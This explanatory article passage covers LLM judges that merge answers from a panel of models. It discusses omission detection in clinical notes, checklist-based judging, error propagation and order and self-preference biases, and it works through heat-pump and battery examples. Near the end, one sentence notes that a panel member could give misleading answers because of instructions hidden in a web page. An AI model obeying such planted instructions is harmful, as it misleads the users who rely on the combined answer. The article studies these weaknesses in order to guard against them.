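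These results come from one GPT-family model that gave short answers with reasoning switched off, so current models may well do better. Two of the designs also ran on a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off. With that model, one design flagged 19 to 21% of the notes with a missing fact and at most 3.6% of the complete notes. The Gemini model was still far better at detecting added or changed facts, scoring at least 0.95 on those and 0.55 to 0.68 on missing facts.

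People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the errors were wrong information or missing information. The task was different, so the comparison is loose.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

The most helpful change was replacing the question "is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. A model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether each one is in the note. This gives the model something definite to look for, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

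Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first uses a separate call for each step. One model lists about 39 facts without seeing the note, another removes weak or repeated entries and grades the importance of the rest, and a checker marks each fact as present or absent. The system flags a note if a critical fact is absent. The second version does everything in one call, with room to reason, and flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. Its instructions came from an automatic search for better prompts, which arrived at the list-and-check method without being told to use it.

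| | Separate calls | One call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Both versions are clear improvements, but they still miss most of the affected notes. If only one note in ten had a missing fact, about half of the flags from the separate calls would be right, compared with about 40% of those from the single call.

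The list alone explains only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of held-out notes, a plain checker scored 0.570 at telling notes with a missing fact from complete versions of the same notes. When it was given the list of facts but still produced a single overall score, it reached 0.634. A system that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. Extra reasoning raised the plain checker to 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it, both still below the system with separate verdicts.

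Averaging those verdicts wasted much of their value, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with a missing fact, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

Both versions almost always failed to flag a note when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of the 57 such notes, the separate calls flagged none and the single call flagged four. These misses matter less for a panel's judge than for a doctor who reads only the section on allergies, because the synthesizer can use a point from anywhere in an answer.

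On 261 real notes from commercial products, the separate calls flagged 22.4% of the notes that an earlier review had cleared, and the single call flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been correct, because real notes leave out more than the researchers' complete notes did and the earlier review may have missed some gaps. The researchers reset the threshold for the single call to suit these notes, but not for the separate calls. The single call then caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. An operator therefore can't use the rates from constructed notes to predict how often a judge will be wrong on other material.

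The company that ran the study sells tools for evaluating AI, and it designed the version with separate calls. It has released the test notes and prompts, so others can check the results.

### What this suggests for a judge's prompt

None of these studies tested a panel's judge, so the following is inference. Asking the judge only "what did the answers miss?" has the same weakness as asking a checker whether anything is missing from a note. A better prompt would have the judge list what an answer to the question should cover and then look for each item in each answer.

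The judge should write this list before it reads the panel's answers. Otherwise, the answers may shape its idea of what matters, and it may miss the same points they omit. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark of checklists for judging answers, hid the candidate answers from the people writing its criteria for a similar reason. They wrote two to ten yes-or-no items per task, each with a single requirement, and included needs that the request only implied. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Since the list depends only on the question, a separate call could write it while the panel is working, which would add cost but little waiting time.

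For commonly requested kinds of report, the list could come from experts' work. *RubricAtlas* (2026) describes a method that collects recurring questions and results from expert reports on companies, industries or policies. The items are specific enough that a report that names a company's capability but makes no comparison with competitors gets credit only for naming the capability. The method scores completeness separately from the validity of the arguments and doesn't check whether the facts are correct, so a report can cover every item and still be wrong.

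For the heat pump, the judge's checks might look like this:

| Point | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate first | Present | Present | Present | Agreement |
| Government grant | Present | Present | Absent | Partial coverage |
| Noise limits for the outdoor unit | Absent | Absent | Present | Unique point |
| Capacity of the wiring | Absent | Absent | Absent | Possible blind spot |

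The judge should quote the passage that supports each "present" mark, so that a vague sentence about costs doesn't count as covering the grant. It also has to compare the answers' claims, because three answers can all cover running costs and still contradict each other.

A list made from the question alone will miss some unique points. If noise limits aren't on the judge's list, the judge won't look for them, and answer C's warning about them could be lost. The judge also needs to go through the answers, add any relevant point that isn't on its list, and check the other answers for it. This second pass can't find points that every answer missed, since it only adds points from the answers.

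Checking whether needed points are present won't find false claims either. In the clinical study, the version with separate calls detected missing facts well but scored only 0.66 on added or changed ones, because a note can contain every fact on the list and still include an invented examination. The single call scored 0.98 on added or changed facts, so one prompt can detect both kinds of error, but a judge that only checks a list of needed points may miss false claims.

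### Needless and false entries

A judge that makes its own list can include points the answer doesn't need. Suppose it lists the cost of drilling a borehole, which only some ground-source heat pumps need. All three answers recommend an air-source model. None mentions drilling, so the judge reports it as a blind spot.

Entries like this will collect in the list of blind spots, because good answers leave out what isn't needed. Say a judge lists 40 points, of which 30 are needed and 10 are not. In Standard Council's results, 27% of the wanted criteria were not met by any panel answer, which here would be about 8 of the 30. If the panel also leaves out all 10 needless points, the judge will report 18 blind spots, 10 of them needless. With a better panel that misses only 3 needed points, 10 of the 13 blind spots will be needless. So as the panel improves, a point's absence from every answer becomes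 weaker evidence that the point is needed.

The clinical study shows that unimportant entries can cause many false alarms. One simple checker listed about 62 facts per consultation without removing the unimportant ones, and wrongly flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. Even with the better list, flagging notes for missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones raised detection from 24.6% to 59.0% but also raised false alarms from 2.7% to 35.7%.

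Grading the entries by importance helps only if the grades are sound. One of the study's authors, a doctor, re-graded ten facts that the system had graded critical and reported missing. Without knowing the system's grades, he rated one of them critical. After looking at the context, he agreed on six. He considered all ten medically relevant, so the system had found real content but often overstated its importance.

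A judge can also list requirements that are wrong. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for programs from a description of what each program should do. Many tests required behaviour that the description never mentioned, or had the wrong expected output. As a result, tests written by GPT-5.1 accepted only 36% of the correct programs, and those by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 44%. Reasoning greatly improved Opus's tests but not GPT-5.1's.

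For a heat pump, the equivalent might be a blind spot about a permit that the owner's country doesn't require. Because OpenRouter's format records a blind spot only as a topic, the report doesn't show the synthesizer whether the owner needs the permit. A judge with web access could look it up before adding the entry. Without web access, it could at least phrase the entry as a question and include why the answer matters to the owner.

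## How the judge's errors reach the final answer

A mistake in the judge's report can reach the user even when every panel answer was right, especially in a system like Standard Council, whose writer receives only the report.

### Errors in the report

In the battery example, the right answer is 2.5 hours (100 MWh ÷ 40 MW). Answer A divided by the inverter's 50 MW limit and got 2 hours. B and C were right, and C added a figure of 2.25 hours if only 90% of the energy is usable. A report on these answers could contain six kinds of error:

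| Error | Example | Possible effect on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | "All three models give 2.5 hours." | The right figure, with more confidence than the panel supports |
| Missed conflict | "2 to 2.5 hours", with nothing under `contradictions` | A range instead of the right figure |
| Invented conflict | 2.25 and 2.5 hours as rival answers | A dispute that doesn't exist |
| Claim credited to the wrong model | Model B with 2 hours and model A with 2.5 | None, unless the synthesizer trusts one model more |
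| Dropped unique point | No entry for the 90% condition | No warning that usable energy matters |
| False blind spot | "No answer considers the inverter's limit." | A needless passage about the limit, or a wrong "correction" to 2 hours |

A single mistake can cause several of these errors. For example, a judge that overlooks the inverter's limit in answer A may leave it out and then list it as a blind spot.

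The judge can also change a number in the final answer by crediting one model's condition to another. If the judge's report attaches C's 90% condition to A's calculation, the synthesizer may divide 90 MWh by 50 MW and get 1.8 hours, a figure that no panel model gave.

Some errors start with a premise that an answer leaves unstated. Answer A didn't state its assumption that the battery runs at full output, so the judge has to infer it. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the conclusions in the podcast interviews they analysed. Speakers left about 40% of definitions and value judgments unstated, compared with 9% of factual claims. A judge that infers the wrong premise can report a conflict between compatible claims or miss a real one.

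### The battery question with a faulty report

Suppose the judge sees 2 hours in one answer and 2.5 in the others, and treats the difference as ordinary uncertainty:

```
consensus:         [ "The battery lasts 2 to 2.5 hours, depending on operating conditions." ]
contradictions:    [ ]
partial_coverage:  [ ]
unique_insights:   [ { model: "C", insight: "2.25 hours if 90% of the energy is usable" } ]
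blind_spots:       [ "Loss of capacity with age" ]
```

The final answer could then read:

> The battery lasts about 2 to 2.5 hours, depending on operating conditions, and 2.25 hours is a reasonable middle estimate. An older battery may hold less energy, so it's worth checking its present capacity.

This is wrong, though it sounds careful. The question fixes the load at 40 MW, so no change in "operating conditions" explains the 2 hours, which came from dividing by the wrong number. The 2.25 hours happens to lie exactly halfway between the two ends of the range, so the synthesizer used it as a midpoint and dropped the condition that gave it meaning.

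A user who needs 2.4 hours of power can't tell from this answer whether the battery is big enough, although the panel's answers contained enough information to work it out. Running at 40 MW for 2.4 hours takes 96 MWh, so the battery is big enough if at least 96% of its energy is usable.

A synthesizer could still correct this answer by redoing the division, because the question contains all the numbers. It couldn't correct the cost of a bridge this way if the report had merged two estimates based on different exchange rates. With the raw answers, it could trace each estimate to its exchange rate, but it would be less likely to do so if the `contradictions` field were empty.

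The report contains one warning sign, a range under `consensus`. No panel model gave a range, so the models can't have agreed on one.

### How many points survive

The judge and the synthesizer each lose some correct points, and these losses accumulate. Suppose the panel's answers contain 100 correct points that only a minority of the models made. If the judge records 80 of them and the synthesizer keeps 90% of those, 72 reach the final answer. If the synthesizer also sees the raw answers and recovers half of the 20 points the judge missed, 82 do.

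The raw answers also contain mistakes that the judge removed. Suppose the panel made 100 false claims too. The judge leaves out 80, and the synthesizer repeats 90% of the other 20, or 18. If seeing the raw answers leads the synthesizer to bring back a tenth of the 80, the final answer contains 26 false claims instead of 18.

| | Correct minority points | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| In the panel's answers | 100 | 100 |
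| In the judge's report | 80 | 20 |
| In the final answer, from the report alone | 72 | 18 |
| In the final answer, from the report and the raw answers | 82 | 26 |

With these invented rates, the raw answers add ten correct points and eight false ones. That is a bad trade if the false claims are about drug doses and the correct points are background. If the panel made only 20 false claims, the raw answers would bring back fewer than two of them, and the trade would look much better.

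Standard Council actually kept 51.1% of the points that only one panel member made, after both steps. If the writer kept 90% of what it received, the analyst must have recorded about 57% of those points. If the analyst recorded 80%, the writer kept only about 64% of what it received. An operator would fix the analyst's prompt in the first case and the writer's in the second. Wu and colleagues traced only two questions through both steps, but they released all 100 reports, so others could count how many of the lost points appear in them.

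### The order of the answers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the model had to predict which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts also tended to score lower, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the predictions over both orders. The shift may therefore partly reflect trouble telling the proposals apart, since a model that can't do so has little besides their order to go on. Averaging removes the order bias but doesn't make the judge any better at telling the proposals apart.

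The order of the answers may affect a panel's judge less than a judge that picks a winner, because a panel's judge mostly lists claims. Order could still affect which answer's version of a point the judge adopts. Shuffling the answers spreads any such advantage across the panel over many questions, but one answer still comes first on each question.

Running the judge twice, the second time with the order reversed, would show which entries depend on the order. In Standard Council, a second report would increase the number of tokens the whole pipeline writes by about a quarter, but it would add little waiting time if the judge wrote both reports at the same time.

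The judge could also extract the claims from each answer separately and compare them afterwards. Fable 5 scored only slightly lower when it rated proposals one at a time (58% instead of 60%).

### Length, tone and wording

A long answer contains more claims than a short one, so a judge that fills its report with whatever it finds will take more from the longest answer. Wu and colleagues told their grader not to judge by "length or polish alone", but they didn't give the analyst that instruction or test whether it worked on the grader.

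Models can be too generous to text that presents a plan convincingly. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 leading models assessed the methods in 1,099 real research proposals, using labels based on reviewers' comments. The models showed a persistent optimism bias, meaning that they judged the proposals too favourably. The test doesn't separate a confident tone from other causes, but a judge with this bias would probably let a weak claim through if an answer stated it firmly.

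In *TASTE*, some pairs of proposals responded to the same prompt. The instructions asked models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt, but they relied on it in 42% of their justifications for these pairs, compared with 5% for pairs with different prompts. Removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, although this was tested on only 18 pairs.

A panel's judge needs the question, so it can't use that remedy directly. It could compare the claims without the question, then use the question to decide which ones matter. It could also record the reason each answer gives for a claim. In the battery report, recording "2 hours, dividing by the inverter's limit" instead of just "2 hours" would have exposed the mistake.

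### Preference for its own text

A judge may favour its own answers or those from a model in the same family. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes an early way to measure this. If GPT-4 gave its own summary of an article a 3 and Claude 2's summary a 2, Claude 2's share of the total was 2/(2+3), or 0.4. A share below 0.5 means that GPT-4 preferred its own summary, but that isn't necessarily bias, because its summary may have been better. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found a broader preference in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to choose products and academic papers described by a language model over those described by people.

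*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgments, and those of related models, even after researchers accounted for the true quality of the responses. Familiarity is one possible cause. A model may also consider a certain style good, and so both write in that style and reward it.

Newer models also favor their own output. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the models in the November round, which included those two, preferred their own output to better human work. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The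 Epoch Brief*), so the November finding may rest on few comparisons. The finding also concerns human work, and a judge might treat another model's answer differently.

An experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues points the other way. Claude Sonnet compared each selected answer with one from Claude Opus, which is from the same model family. When the selected answers also came from Opus, their win rate was exactly 0.5, so Sonnet had no preference. When the panel mixed Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the selected answers' win rate was 0.958. More than nine in ten of those answers therefore probably came from GPT or Gemini, and Sonnet preferred them to Opus's. If Sonnet favors its own family, the preference was too weak to matter in this experiment.

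Hiding the models' names may not help much. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, graded 25 pieces of Python code. The researchers randomly attributed each piece to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude gave about the same grades to code labeled as its own and code labeled as Codex's, and Codex graded code with its own label only slightly higher than code with Claude's. Both gave somewhat higher grades to code labeled as human.

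If the preference comes from the text, anonymous labels won't remove it. Standard Council removes the models' names but passes on their answers word for word, including any phrases or habits of style that could identify the models. Having another model reword all the answers would hide more of these clues, but each rewrite could lose a condition or change a claim.

A simpler way to avoid the problem is to use a judge from a model family that isn't on the panel. Standard Council does this by using Grok as its analyst. The sample configuration in vLLM's announcement instead uses Gemini 3 Flash as both the judge and one of the three panel models. With OpenRouter's default panel, a user who adds Fusion to a Claude, GPT or Gemini model usually gets a judge that reads its own answer or one from a closely related model. An outside judge is an improvement only if it is about as capable as the one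 it replaces.

### Likeness to the judge's own answer

A more basic objection is that a judge can recognize a good answer only by comparing it with the one it would have given. If so, the panel adds nothing, because the judge will approve whatever matches its own answer.

Questions with known answers can test whether the judge only looks for the panel answer that matches its own. Suppose the judge first answers 200 questions alone and gets 80 wrong, and the panel's answers include a correct one for 50 of those 80. A judge that only looked for its own answer would almost never choose the correct one on those 50.

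Kim's test on 200 FRAMES questions came close to this design, and its results contradict the strict form of the objection, that the aggregator only looks for its own answer. Seeing a strong panel raised the aggregator's accuracy by 15.5 points, so it accepted right answers to at least 31 questions that it had missed alone. Seeing a weak panel lowered its accuracy, so it also gave up some of its own right answers for other models' wrong ones.

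When the answers offer no evidence that the judge can check, the judge may rely on its own opinion. It might then choose a wrong answer because the style resembles its own or because it holds the same mistaken belief, and these causes would call for different remedies. To find out which is responsible, an operator could reword the wrong answer in the judge's style and the right answer in another style, then swap the styles. If the judge's choice follows the style, a judge from another model family should help. If it chooses the wrong claim both times, it probably has the same misconception as the model that wrote it.

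Removing a judge's preference for its own style wouldn't make the judge reliable. All the proposals in *TASTE* came from Claude Opus 4.6, so a judge's opinion of that model's style gave it little reason to prefer one proposal to another. Most of the models judging them still did no better than chance.

### Mistakes the judge shares with the panel

Different models often make the same mistakes, and the judge is also a model. If it shares the panel's mistake, it will list a false claim as an agreement, regardless of the order, style or labels of the answers. Catching the mistake requires evidence from outside the models.

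Models seem to judge much better when they can get such evidence. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from the results. A separate model wrote the code, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3 over the best human attempts, meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the experimental computation. The estimate is rough (interval 1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight tasks.

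In *TASTE*, by contrast, models had to judge proposals without running anything. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that people spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but it didn't reliably help the other models. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in *TASTE*, so feedback from experiments may explain only part of the difference.

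For a panel, the nearest equivalent to an experiment is a search or a calculation. An operator could have the judge check the few claims the final recommendation depends on, including those that nobody disputes. In the heat-pump example, the judge would check the running costs and the grant before the general advice about insulation.

A panel member that gives misleading answers, by accident or because of instructions hidden in a web page, can exploit any of these weaknesses.

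### What each check would find

The faulty battery report is a useful test, because its mistake looks like caution:

| Check | Would it find the false range? |
|---|---|
| Shuffled and anonymous answers | Only if the order or the names caused the mistake |
| A judge from another family | Possibly, if that model doesn't make the same slip |
| Looking up disputed claims | No, because the report lists no dispute |
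| A second judge | Yes, if it reports the conflict and somebody compares the two reports |
| Comparing the final answer with the report | No, because the two match |
| Comparing the report with the panel's answers | Yes, because answer A doesn't support a range |
| A person reading only the report | Only if the range under `consensus` looks suspicious |

Comparing the final answer with the judge's report finds mistakes the synthesizer made. In the survival example, 28 of the 100 correct points disappear. This check could find the 8 that the judge recorded and the synthesizer dropped, but not the 20 that the judge never recorded. It could also catch a condition that the synthesizer separated from its number, as happened with the 2.25 hours.

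Finding the judge's own errors requires checking its output against the panel's answers. The judge could attach a short quotation from each model to every claim it lists as an agreement. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the answer, and a model or a person can check whether it supports the claim. Answer A's "2 hours" would fail the second check. Quotations would also expose claims credited to the wrong model, though they can't reveal points the judge left out.

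A second judge can find some of the points the first one misses. If each judge records 80% of the correct minority points and their misses are unrelated, together they record 96%, and about 86% reach the final answer. If they miss the same points, the second judge recovers none of them. Merging the two reports also combines their invented conflicts and false blind spots. Keeping only the entries that both judges made would remove many of these errors, but if the judges' misses are unrelated, it would also leave only 64% of the correct minority points.

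In the Standard Council study, Wu and colleagues' two graders agreed on the better answer for 93.3% of questions when Standard Council was compared with Grok alone, which scored far lower. They agreed on only 60% when it was compared with Claude, which had almost the same average score. A disagreement between two judges may therefore mean that the point is close and needs evidence, rather than that one judge is careless.

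Three graders in the experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues agreed even less. For answers selected from the main panel, their average kappa was 0.095, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers randomized the order of the answers for each comparison during selection, so a fixed order is unlikely to explain the disagreement. An operator should test a second judge on answers with known conflicts before relying on it, because a judge that calls almost everything a tie, like the grader the researchers excluded, provides no check on the first.

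### A person reading the report

A saved report can show which models took each side of a conflict, how the judge settled it and which claims the judge left out. The finished answer usually contains none of this. Standard Council's analyst must give reasons for excluding unsupported claims, so a reader can look up why the insurance answer doesn't rank the insurers. vLLM's saved record can also include the panel's full answers and the routing rule that chose Fusion.

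A point that the judge overlooked is missing from both the report and the final answer, so the reader can find it only in the panel's answers. But reading everything is slow, since one of Standard Council's reports alone takes about half an hour. A reader with ten minutes could start with the conflicts and exclusions, look for ranges among the agreements, and check two or three important claims against the panel's answers.

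The report could make this easier by putting the cause of each conflict first. Koçak and colleagues separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were resolved. In the battery example, the disagreement between 2 and 2.5 hours is derivative. Its root is the choice of divisor, which a reader can settle quickly.

It is still unclear whether people make better decisions after seeing models disagree. The Standard Council study had no human participants, and Zahweh and colleagues' test used a simulated user. Real users may side with the model they already like, or ignore the disagreement.

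The closest evidence comes from people who discussed their disagreements. For *TASTE*, ten safety researchers rated proposals alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the pair that had discussed the same proposals separately. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which went from 53% to 49%. Among ratings that researchers were strongly confident about, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, though the 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons. Discussion may have made the researchers' confidence a better guide to which judgments others would share, without improving their judgments in general.

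Judging by transcripts of the discussions, a good report could settle some disagreements but not others. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing, so an exact quotation might have been enough. In 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, which a search could have found. The two largest groups were different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave (23%) and different views on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count (21%). For those, a report can set out each position and the reasons for it, but the reader has to decide between them.
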